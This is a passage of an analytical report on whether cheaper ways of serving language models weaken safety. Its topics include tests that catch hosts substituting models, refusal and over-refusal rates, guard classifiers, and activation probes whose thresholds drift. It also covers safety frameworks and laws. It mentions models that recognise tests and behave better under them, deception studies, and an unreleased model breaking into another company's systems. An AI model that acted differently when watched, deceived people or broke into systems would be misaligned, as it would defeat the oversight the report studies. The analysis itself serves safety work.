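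*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use, including different temperatures, penalties for repeated words, a default system prompt, and weights at eight or four bits. The tester scores each answer by how improbable it is under the advertised model, and adjusts one temperature setting to fit the whole batch, which removes shifts that affect all the answers alike. If a cheaper model handles a tenth of the requests, some answers should still have unusually high scores, so the tester counts those more than three standard deviations above the score expected under the advertised model. The test raises an alarm only if this count is higher than any configuration on the list would normally produce. For short answers from one Qwen model, that means more than seven in 200.

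| Change by the host | API-TAIL | IRIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different temperature | Legitimate | Not a target |
| Repetition penalties | Legitimate | Not a target |
| Four-bit weights | Some formats legitimate | A cheat |
| Cheaper model for some requests | Substitution | Substitution |

In simulated audits of 26 ordinary hosts, API-TAIL's false alarm rate was at most 7% for every host. When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model. When that release ran on the developer's own platform with default settings, the detection rate never exceeded 7%. Tolerating differences among ordinary hosts also weakens other tests. When Mei and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm calibrated their own adaptations of the two older methods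 on the same list, neither could detect a 10% substitution at all.

No single configuration of a model is the genuine one, even for its developer. The researchers had found that the official Qwen endpoint seems to apply a repetition penalty. When they removed such penalties from the list of accepted configurations, API-TAIL flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits. Another host, which openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

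Both methods choose which changes to look for with billing in mind, but a safety test should choose differently. API-TAIL lists four-bit weights as legitimate, but some of the four-bit models that Kadadekar tested had lost most of their refusals. IRIS leaves out reasoning effort on the grounds that a lower setting earns the host nothing. That may hold for customers who pay by the token, but subscribers pay a flat fee, so a provider saves computing power when the model reasons less. A safety tester could adapt API-TAIL by listing only configurations in which somebody has measured the model's refusals. The adapted test might still miss unlisted configurations, since hosts that served four-bit floating-point weights nearly always passed when their answers were short.

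### Different hosts, same open model

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, tests other companies that host its models. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot published a verifier for Kimi K2 hosts in 2025, and that the current Kimi Vendor Verifier sends a host about 4,000 requests. The verifier checks whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format, and whether it can handle images, long chains of reasoning and coding tasks. Customers would notice problems in these areas, and a host that fails on tool calls has a specific fault to fix. But a host can recognize a fixed set of questions and handle them differently from other requests.

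Wu and colleagues at Tencent compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service. They sent each host 12 prompts many times, requesting one token each time, and found that all six gave measurably different answers from the official service. They found no difference when they compared the official service with itself. The result covers only those prompts in that period, and it doesn't show whether a host had changed the precision, the software or the model.

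They also looked for rare, large deviations in 20 longer texts from each host. DigitalOcean had the second-smallest average deviation of the six hosts but the largest extreme deviations. On a graduate-level science exam, neither average nor extreme deviation was closely related to accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents, DigitalOcean's pass rate fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks with the least model output to 13.6% on the quarter with the most.

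The rare deviations may have caused the poor results on the long tasks, but the researchers present this only as a possibility. Long tasks tend to be harder on any host, and DigitalOcean's gap to the comparison host did not grow steadily with length. The researchers also ran the tasks at a different time from the other tests. Running both at the same time, on several hosts, would be a stronger test.

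Resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models, can substitute a different model, a much larger change than altering the precision of the original. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. In one case, customers who asked for GPT-5 received GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model, so safety tests of GPT-5 did not apply to the answers they got.

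Such checks may become harder as companies use models as agents. *AgentProv* points out that many agent services return only a structured action, such as a command to run, and not the text that the older tests depend on. It proposes identifying models by their choice of tools instead, because different models tend to choose different tools when several would do the job.

### Is an undetectable change harmless?

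Defenders of the ordinary-variance view can cite the undetected eight-bit models as evidence. If 100 questions and 10,000 reference answers can't distinguish two versions of a model, most users will lose nothing by getting the second. This is a good argument when the model is used for everyday conversation. Outside tests may even be stricter than users need, since log-probability tracking can detect changes that no reader would notice.

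The argument is much weaker for safety, partly because tests that use Wikipedia passages, random digits or the letter "x" do not measure refusals. A tester who never sends a harmful request is unlikely to detect a change like the one in Yi-1.5-9B, which refused fewer harmful requests with a four-bit cache while its perplexity hardly changed.

Even a test made up of harmful requests is usually too small to detect a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the rate of unsafe answers. With that rise, a service that receives a million harmful requests would give 1,000 more unsafe answers.

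Rare faults are also more likely to affect agents, because each task can take many responses. If one response in 500 is badly wrong, a short test will usually miss it, but an agent that needs 200 responses to finish a task has a 33% chance of producing at least one. The agent may correct many of these mistakes, but some, such as deleting a database, are harder to undo.

An attacker who tries hundreds of wordings until one works can find a weakness that an average over ordinary traffic would never show.

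So the reply works only if the test measures the behaviour someone is worried about, under the conditions where that behaviour could fail, and could have detected the smallest change that would matter.

### What providers could add

A provider could answer many of these questions from its own records. If it logs which configuration handled each request, it can count the requests that went to the wrong servers and tell the affected customers. Outsiders would have to estimate the number from a sample.

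Customers would also benefit from a configuration identifier, a code in each response that changes whenever the provider alters the weights, precision, software, reasoning effort or system prompt. A company that tested a product in March could then tell in June whether it needed to test again. Wu and colleagues caution that the provider controls such information, so a tester should treat it as evidence, not proof. Outside monitoring could help check the identifier, because a jump in the log probabilities while the identifier stays the same would mean that the provider had either missed or hidden a change.

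At present, a small difference between two quantized files of the same open model may be harmless variation or a sign of tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) recommends that whoever quantizes a model record the software and hardware used and choose settings that always produce the same file, so that anyone could repeat the quantization and compare the results.

Verifiable computation would let customers check the provider's claims mathematically instead of trusting them. In one approach, the server produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated the answer. Chauvin and colleagues report that producing this proof with a system called zkLLM takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, far too long for a chat service. TOPLOC, which needs less computation, has the server store a compact fingerprint of its calculations that somebody with the same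 weights can check later. Special hardware can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded. All three methods need the provider's cooperation. They can show that a customer received the configuration the provider declared, but not whether that configuration refuses harmful requests, which has to be tested separately.

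## Whether changed outputs mean more harm

A provider that knows a model refuses less often under a given configuration still doesn't know how much harm to expect. Answering a request that the model would otherwise have refused causes harm only if the answer helps someone do something harmful and no other safeguard blocks it. A serving change could also make a model more dangerous in ways that refusal tests don't measure.

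### What a refusal rate leaves out

Most of the tests described so far use harmful requests and sort the answers into two groups. In their study of quantized caches, for instance, Xu and colleagues labelled each answer as refused or complied. Under this scheme, working instructions for a weapon and a vague paragraph from an encyclopedia both count as complied.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, estimated how much of a fall in refusals came from harmful answers. They gave 520 harmful requests to eight models with fewer than two billion weights, at both 16-bit and 4-bit precision. A program that searched for refusal phrases found that refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4-bit precision. Two people then labelled a sample of answers, and the researchers used the labels to correct the count. Of the 4.7 points,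 about 2.6 were answers that gave harmful help, 1.0 were answers that neither refused nor did harm, and 1.1 were refusals that the program had missed.

The split is uncertain. The two labellers often disagreed at first, and the correction assumes that the same share of answers with similar automatic scores is harmful at both precisions. If that share were 2.6 percentage points lower at four bits, there would be no rise in harmful answers, and the sample is far too small to rule this out. However, a separate classifier run on all the answers labelled 3.9 percentage points more of them harmful at four bits, so harmful answers probably did increase.

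A damaged model may refuse less but also be less useful to a wrongdoer. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 78% of unsafe requests at four bits, up from 57%. But 42% of its answers to those requests were highly repetitive, up from 3%. Its success rate on programming problems also fell from 41% to 9%, so it would be little help to most people trying to write malware.

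Refusal rates also give every request the same weight. A better estimate of the change in harm would be

Σ N_k × Δp_k × h_k

where N_k is the number of requests of kind k, Δp_k is the change in the chance of a harmful answer, and h_k is the average damage one such answer does. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests for copyrighted text and 100 for help with a weapon. If compliance rises by two points on the first kind and one point on the second, users get 200 more copyright answers and one more weapon answer. That one answer matters more if it does over 200 times as much damage.

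Some evidence suggests that unstable refusals are concentrated among milder requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using different random seeds and temperatures. About nine in ten copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 80% of the runs gave the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. But some hacking requests were also unstable, and because Larsen varied the sampling settings rather than the precision, compression might affect different requests.

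A test that uses only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, which means declining a harmless question because it sounds dangerous. Abbas and colleagues tested for it with 250 such questions. The average refusal rate barely changed at four bits (18.6% to 19.1%), but the rate rose by 22 percentage points in one Qwen model and fell by 15 in another. The second model still refused about 99% of harmful requests, so the cheaper version was arguably better for its users.

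### Deception, unauthorized actions and awareness of tests

No published study appears to have compared strategic deception, deliberate unauthorized action or awareness of being tested across serving configurations, although a few come close.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 300 requests to deceive somebody. It complied with 43% of them at 16 bits, 54% in one four-bit format and 45% in another (AWQ). An 11-point gap would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons, but the researchers made about a dozen, which raises the odds of seeing one. The test measures whether the model refuses to help with deception, so it doesn't show whether the model would mislead its own user to reach a goal. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), which tests the truthfulness of quantized models, lists that kind of deception among the things it does not fully capture.

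*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception on ordinary questions in 16 models and found that temperature was not a main driver of the results. That check did not cover precision, caching or reasoning effort. For a fuller test, researchers could run one model in two configurations through the simulation from *LH-Deception* (2025), a long series of tasks under a supervisor. In that simulation, deception across 11 frontier models increased when events put the model under pressure, a pattern that does not show up in short tests.

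The nearest evidence on unauthorized action is about agents that add steps to a procedure. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) gave compressed models two written procedures and asked for the exact steps of one. They counted a step as wrong if it belonged to neither that procedure nor its listed exception. A Mistral model compressed by low-rank truncation, which replaces each table of weights with a simpler approximation, added 1.7 wrong steps per question. Its perplexity had risen by 7%, within the 15% that the researchers describe as the usual limit. A version whose weights were pruned enough to raise perplexity by a similar amount added no wrong steps.

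Commercial providers use low-rank truncation much less often than quantization. Models passed the same test under moderate quantization and failed only when the researchers quantized them more heavily. The models also only listed the steps, without carrying them out. Listing a wrong step is a mistake rather than a decision to exceed instructions, but an agent that acted on it could still delete the wrong files.

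A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better during the test than in use. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) compares models of different sizes, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares stages of training. Both look for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity, so researchers with access to the weights could repeat the measurements on a quantized copy. Until somebody does, nobody knows whether cheaper serving makes models better or worse at recognizing a test.

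### Larger sources of change

Defenders of the ordinary-variance view can point out that providers and customers routinely change models' behaviour in other ways. Larsen tested prompts at 20 combinations of temperature and seed, and 18% to 28% of them, depending on the model, received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% received more than one, partly because the AI judge was inconsistent. Prasad and Pal also found temperature more worrying than four-bit weights.

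Larsen's percentages seem too large when compared with the flip rates for quantization, because 20 runs give an answer more chances to change than two. If a model refuses a prompt 98% of the time, two runs will disagree about 4% of the time, but 20 runs will include at least one answer that isn't a refusal 33% of the time. Average compliance also changed little. It was lowest, at 3%, at a temperature of 1, though Larsen suspects that some of the answers at that temperature were merely incoherent.

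A fairer comparison sets the effect of quantization beside the spread between runs. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, a Llama model with eight billion weights gave safe answers 83.3% of the time at full precision and 80.6% with AWQ. The standard deviation at full precision was 3.3 points, so the drop could be noise. A Gemma model lost half a point in FP8, with a standard deviation of 1.5. (Another eight-bit method, SmoothQuant, broke the Gemma model so thoroughly that almost every answer was invalid, which any check would catch.)

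Quantization and sampling are also less separate than this argument suggests. *TempQuant* (2026) reports that a three-bit Qwen model at a temperature of 0.6 spreads its probabilities as widely, on average, as the 16-bit version does at 0.74. Compressing a model this far therefore in effect raises its temperature, even if the provider leaves the temperature setting unchanged.

Model updates and system prompts can have larger effects than either. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless, and Zhu and colleagues found that a system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules was much easier to detect than rounding. A provider with a limited budget therefore has good reason to test a new model more thoroughly than a new number format. But developers usually test new models before release, and a smaller change can leave more risk if nobody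 tests it.

### Guards behind the model

Many services also use a guard model to classify the user's prompt, and often the answer too, as safe or unsafe. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current open guard models have between one and nine billion weights.

Suppose a serving change raises a model's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 1.0% to 1.5%, and a guard blocks 90% of those answers. The share that reaches users then rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. The guard has cut the increase from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, which is a strong argument against alarm over small changes in refusals. But the number of harmful answers reaching users still grows by half, and the calculation assumes that the guard blocks the same share of the new harmful answers as of the old ones. If compression mainly affects borderline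 requests, the guard may be less accurate on those too.

Real guard models may catch fewer harmful answers. In the sample that Abbas and colleagues had people label, the WildGuard classifier caught 81% of the harmful answers, and Llama Guard 3, a smaller classifier, caught 56%. The sample had unusually many difficult cases, so both would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

Providers also have the same reasons to compress a guard as to compress the model behind it. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that quantizing its guard with GPTQ cut memory use to less than a quarter and kept over 98% of its accuracy on benchmarks. That is encouraging, but compression may also change the kinds of mistakes a guard makes.

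*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) reports such a shift in a small model that decides whether an agent may run a command without asking a human. The four-billion-weight version wrongly approved 41% of unsafe commands at 16 bits and 89% with AWQ. Yet its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unsafe command as riskier than a random safe one, fell by only 0.065. The compressed model could still distinguish safe from unsafe commands fairly well, but its scores had moved relative to the fixed cut-off for approval. Even the original far exceeded the researchers' limit of 17%, so no careful company would have used it. Compression barely affected the ranking in the eight-billion-weight version.

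A guard that runs on the same software as the model can also share its bugs. A bug like the one that made Claude's servers drop the most probable token could make a guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" give the opposite verdict. Anthropic did not report this happening, but the possibility is a reason to run the guard on separate software, or at least to test the two together.

A provider could spend some of the savings from cheaper serving on better guards. If quantization cuts the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 0.6, and a second guard costs 0.1 cent, the provider can check every answer again and still save 0.3 cents. If the second guard blocked half of the harmful answers that would otherwise get through, users would receive a quarter fewer of them even if the compressed model produced 50% more. So a cheaper configuration can be safer overall, but this depends on the provider spending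 part of the saving on safety, and a company short of chips has many other uses for the capacity it frees.

### Monitors that read the model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier that checks a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for signs of a harmful request. Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out. Google has studied probes for production use in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). But a serving change also alters the activations, so a probe is less independent of the model than a separate guard is.

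Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, changed the models and retested the probes without retraining them. Quantization lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 cases, while lighter forms of further training did so in 43% to 54%. Updating the model therefore disrupts this safeguard far more than compressing it does. Steering, which changes behaviour by adjusting the activations, also survives compression. In *One Vector or Many?* (2026), adjustments fitted at full precision removed about nine tenths of a model's toxicity, both at that precision and at eight and four bits.

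Batching and changes between 16-bit and 32-bit formats matter even less when the probe reads only the prompt. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that they changed 0.076% of verdicts in that case. When the probe read the model's own answer, 2.8% of verdicts had changed by the twentieth token, mostly because the model had written something different. The rate was 12.9% where the text had diverged and about 0.15% where it had not. The probes gained about as many detections as they lost. Khatri tested them on film reviews and spam, not dangerous requests, and did not quantize the weights.

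A probe that ranks prompts well can still misclassify them if its alarm threshold no longer suits its scores. Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above 5, and a change to the model adds 1 to every score. The ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags harmless prompts that used to score 4.5.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes on public models before and after updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts before the update. In the worst case, the probe flagged 15% afterwards, although no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. One update shifted scores the other way, and the probe's detection of harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%. A provider that checked only AUROC would have missed both failures.

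Those updates were new models rather than new number formats, and it is less clear whether thresholds hold after quantization, because Duan's comparison of quantization with further training relies mainly on ranking. Shire and Kim mention one study in which a probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts after pruning. A threshold that no longer holds is simple to fix. In the first set of updates, they restored the intended false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. A provider could do the same each time it changes precision.

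### Many users and many steps

A serving change on a large platform can reach every user within hours. A fault in a shared service affects the customers of every company that uses it, whereas a mistake by a company running its own model would affect only that company's customers. An attacker who finds a wording that works against the new configuration can also use it wherever that configuration runs. But the provider can reverse the change for everyone at once, which nobody can do for four-bit copies that people have already downloaded to their laptops.

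Because rare errors add up over an agent's long task, a small increase in their rate matters too. If each step has a probability p of a serious error, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Over 200 steps, an error rate of 0.10% per step gives an 18% chance of at least one error. If a serving change raises the rate to 0.15%, the chance rises to 26%. These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions.

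Errors may not be independent. If they occurred only in the hardest tenth of tasks, each step in those tasks would have to fail 1% of the time to give the same average. The chance that a random task contains an error would then be only 8.7%, and it would rise only to 9.5% after the change, because most of the hard tasks already contained an error. Dependence can also make one error as damaging as many, for example when an agent misreads a file early on and bases the next 50 steps on its mistake.

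The formula also leaves out error recovery. If an agent repairs 80% of its serious errors before they do damage, the chance of at least one lasting error is 3.9% before the change and 5.8% after it. But a cheaper configuration might also make the agent worse at checking its own work. If the agent repairs only 70% of its serious errors after the change, the chance is more than double the original 3.9%.

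| Assumption, for 200 steps | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors, no repair | 18% | 26% |
| Errors only in the hardest tenth of tasks, no repair | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| Independent errors, agent repairs 80% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Independent errors, repairs fall from 80% to 70% | 3.9% | 8.6% |

A provider can't tell which row applies by testing single answers. It would have to run whole tasks in both configurations and record which errors the agent made and which it repaired. For actions that can't be undone, the relevant error rate is the one before any repair.

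## What safety frameworks and laws require when serving changes

Current rules rarely require a provider to test whether a cheaper configuration is less safe, although testing is the only way to find out. Laws in Europe and the United States, and developers' own safety policies, require new assessments after some changes, but they mostly define those changes by gains in a model's capabilities. Compressing the cache or lowering the reasoning effort tends to make a model slightly less capable, so either change can weaken refusals without triggering an assessment.

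### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out the details. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognize that they should consider the software around a model and the "computing resources available at inference", as far as they can foresee them. The risk assessment therefore covers how a provider serves a model, at least in principle.

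The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes two levels of testing under the Code. Developers run lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life, and a full assessment before release and before any update to the Model Report, which sets out why they consider the model's risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the full process applies to major decisions, such as releasing a new model or a "significant update" of an existing one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, each developer specifies its own evaluation triggers in a safety framework.

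OpenAI applies this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It will update a Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. The Code's examples include an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer, because longer thinking can make it more capable. They don't include a decrease, although the list is only illustrative.

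A new cache format that made a model refuse much less often could well meet this standard. But the provider needs grounds to believe that refusals have fallen, and it may have none unless it runs a test. The rule therefore helps mainly with damage that somebody has already noticed.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A serving change that weakened refusals without affecting capabilities might not lead to an update either.

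A more useful part of the framework would be the record OpenAI makes when it accepts a model's risks, which lists "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". OpenAI could include serving changes there, such as any cache format below 16 bits. Engineers who wanted to compress the cache would then know in advance that they had to test refusals.

The Code also requires signatories to document each model. According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm AKD, they have to update the documentation for new versions of the same model and keep the old documents for ten years. The topics include the model's properties, training and energy consumption, but none is specifically about how the provider serves the model.

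### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Changing the cache or router does not modify the model in any ordinary sense, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it need not publish a report. Quantizing the weights is less clear because it changes the numbers that make up the model. The law gives no numerical threshold for "substantially" and leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide.

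OpenAI uses the same governance framework for California, but it states its main trigger for updating a report only for models covered by the EU Act. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's approach and leaves much the same question open.

These laws also focus on very large harms. OpenAI's framework covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If a cheaper configuration helped with slightly more fraud, the developer could probably decide that the framework didn't apply to the change, however many customers it affected.

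### The developers' own policies

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, instead requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

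Serving the same model more cheaply will hardly ever make it significantly more capable, but Anthropic's policy can still cover the change if it weakens a safeguard. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It also plans to keep guard classifiers "at least as robust as" its original ones. If quantizing a guard classifier made it much easier to get around, Anthropic would fall short of that plan.

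A Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. Anthropic could therefore weaken a safeguard the day after that date and not report it for about seven months. Under the policy, Anthropic will also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes don't significantly increase risk, but for temporary changes it promises only to report the noteworthy cases. All six changes behind the complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026 lasted less than five weeks.

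Anthropic usually decides for itself what is noteworthy. Its policy requires outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions quantization in a footnote. If a model is below the company's "High" threshold, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that they have become significantly more capable. (A model reaches High if, for example, it could help a novice make a known biological weapon.) This is reasonable for severe harms, because if the original model couldn't help a novice build a weapon, rounding its weights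 is very unlikely to give it that ability, so losing some refusals matters less.

The exemption does not cover Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is above High. Because Astra can do serious damage, its safety depends heavily on refusals, monitoring and limits on access. Losing refusals therefore matters much more than it would for a less capable model.

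The relevant trigger for a model like Astra is a "significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant features. A four-bit version that refused far less would plausibly qualify too. An internal group of company leaders decides unclear cases, but only if someone notices them and brings them to the group.

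This wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a newer process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. Compressing the cache of a released model doesn't move the model to a new stage, so this rule doesn't require a review either.

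The table shows how each document treats a change that does not make the model more capable.

| Document | Lower precision | Different cache or routing | Lower reasoning effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Open; counts if it materially undermines the case for safety | Same | Same, though only an increase is among the examples |
| California's SB 53 | Open | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
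| New York's RAISE Act | Open | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Anthropic's policy | Counts only if it weakens a safeguard noticeably | Same | Same |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ordinarily exempt below High; otherwise open | Open | Open |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies also don't bind other companies. They don't cover a host that compresses another developer's open model to four bits, even though this compression may weaken the model's refusals more than any of the changes Anthropic made to Claude.

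### What developers disclose about the tested configuration

To test whether a model is dangerous, OpenAI uses the "highest-capability tier of system settings" and a version of the model that almost never refuses, rather than the configuration most customers will use. If this version can't help with a weapon, a cheaper version with its refusals intact almost certainly can't either. The result therefore covers a wide range of configurations without a separate test of each.

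The same method provides no evidence about how often the released model refuses. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, the developer needs to run separate tests on the configuration that customers get.

Readers would expect to find that configuration in the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, and to provide information about the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to include evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour. Neither commitment expressly requires the company to name the number format, cache format or software used to produce a result. A system card can contain more than the policy requires, but readers have no assurance that two refusal rates in it were measured on the same configuration,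 or that either configuration matches the one used in the public service.

A few lines beside each safety result would fix this. They could list the precision of the weights and cache, reasoning effort, system prompt, software version and any guard models, and state whether the test requests went through the same router as customers' requests.

### What exact-stack testing would cost

If exact-stack testing became a rule for providers, nobody could claim a tested refusal rate for an untested configuration. One difficulty is the number of configurations. A provider with four chip families, two weight formats, three cache formats and three levels of reasoning effort has 72.

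Computing time is a weak reason not to test every configuration. A paired test with a margin of half a percentage point needs about 3,400 harmful prompts per configuration if 1% of the labels flip. With answers of 1,000 tokens, testing all 72 configurations would produce about 245 million tokens. A rack of 72 chips would generate these in about ten minutes at Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens a second.

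The staff time required is a better reason not to test every combination. A test of that size has 80% power, so it will fail to show equivalence for one harmless configuration in five. Even if none of the 72 configurations had made the model less safe, about 14 would fail on the first attempt, and an engineer would have to investigate each one or rerun the test with more prompts. Long agent tasks and attacks by human experts cost far more than single questions, and nobody could repeat them for every combination.

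Providers have accepted large costs for safety when they thought the risk justified it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. That figure doesn't show what testing configurations would cost, but ten minutes on one rack would cost a tiny fraction as much.

Frequent changes are another difficulty. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that advances in reasoning allow it to improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". It responded by building automated evaluations that it can run more often. Such evaluations also work for changes to number formats and caches, provided they test refusals.

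Safety staff also have more urgent problems. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and nobody has attributed the break-in to number formats. Anthropic's experience also supports the objection. Until October 2024 its policy called for a full assessment every three months, and Anthropic found that this made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late and that the delay allowed better work. Those broad assessments needed experts, unlike automatic refusal tests, but requiring a full assessment after each serving change would repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

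### Continuous tests, identifiers and notice

A test before release can't detect a fault that begins afterwards, but continuous testing can, by mixing harmful test prompts into live traffic. Suppose a provider sends 500 of these prompts a day to a model that normally answers 1% of them, or five. A routing fault then affects 0.8% of requests, and the model answers half of the harmful prompts affected. That adds about two unsafe answers a day, too few to notice in one day's results. After a week, the total would typically be 49 instead of 35. Without the fault, a total that high would occur less than 2% of the time.

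A provider that checked its totals every week would therefore get about one false alarm a year, which seems acceptable. But the test prompts have to come from many accounts, because sticky routing like Anthropic's might never send one account's prompts to the faulty servers. The provider also needs to change the prompts regularly, or it may train later models to refuse those wordings.

The configuration identifier published with every answer can be an arbitrary code that shows only that something has changed. The provider can keep the list of what each code means and let an auditor or regulator inspect it. This would protect the trade secrets about hardware and software that providers might otherwise object to revealing. Competitors would still learn how often the configuration changes, but that reveals much less than how it works.

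Producing the identifier should not be hard for a company that keeps good records. Anthropic's 2024 security plans, which it described as non-binding, included a rule that engineers must define all new production infrastructure in code before it goes live. A provider that did this could calculate the identifier from that code and related settings, so nobody would have to remember to update it.

Advance notice also helps customers, particularly those who run the model inside their own product. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' records would want time to test a lower reasoning effort before it became the default. But notice of every new batch size would be useless to it, and staff who received such messages daily would soon stop reading them.

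### How medical regulators handle planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical software. A manufacturer may need new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety, yet AI software improves through frequent updates. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

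The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for two new models of scanner. It might commit to finding at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. The company can release a retrained version that meets both conditions, but not one that finds only 91% of the strokes. To make the software look for tumours as well, the company has to apply again, because that is a new use.

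An AI provider could write the same kind of plan for its serving configuration. The plan would list the cache formats, batch sizes and effort levels the provider expects to use, the refusal test each must pass, and how far the score may fall. The provider would have to set that limit before seeing any results, so it couldn't decide afterwards that a two-point fall is acceptable. Ordinary changes would go ahead without a meeting, so engineers would have little reason to avoid the process.

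The EU's AI Act already uses this idea for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Broadly, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned for in the original assessment doesn't count as substantial. The rule doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such, but legislators could extend it.

The comparison is imperfect because the FDA reads a plan before it approves the device and can reject a weak one, whereas an AI provider that wrote a plan only for itself could choose an easy test and a wide margin. Stroke software also performs one task, and the manufacturer can measure its performance. A chat model may receive requests about weapons, fraud or self-harm, and may also control a computer. If a plan set a limit only for refusals, the model's other behaviour could get worse by any amount without breaching it.

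### Three changes under a tiered rule

A tiered rule would turn Kadadekar's advice to test the riskiest serving changes first into fixed requirements. Three examples show how it might work.

| Change | Test before release | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New batch size | Compare scores and wording with the old size | Internal record |
| FP8 cache | Paired refusal test on the same model, with short and long prompts | New identifier |
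| Lower default reasoning effort | Refusals, long agent tasks and monitors at the new setting | New identifier and advance notice |

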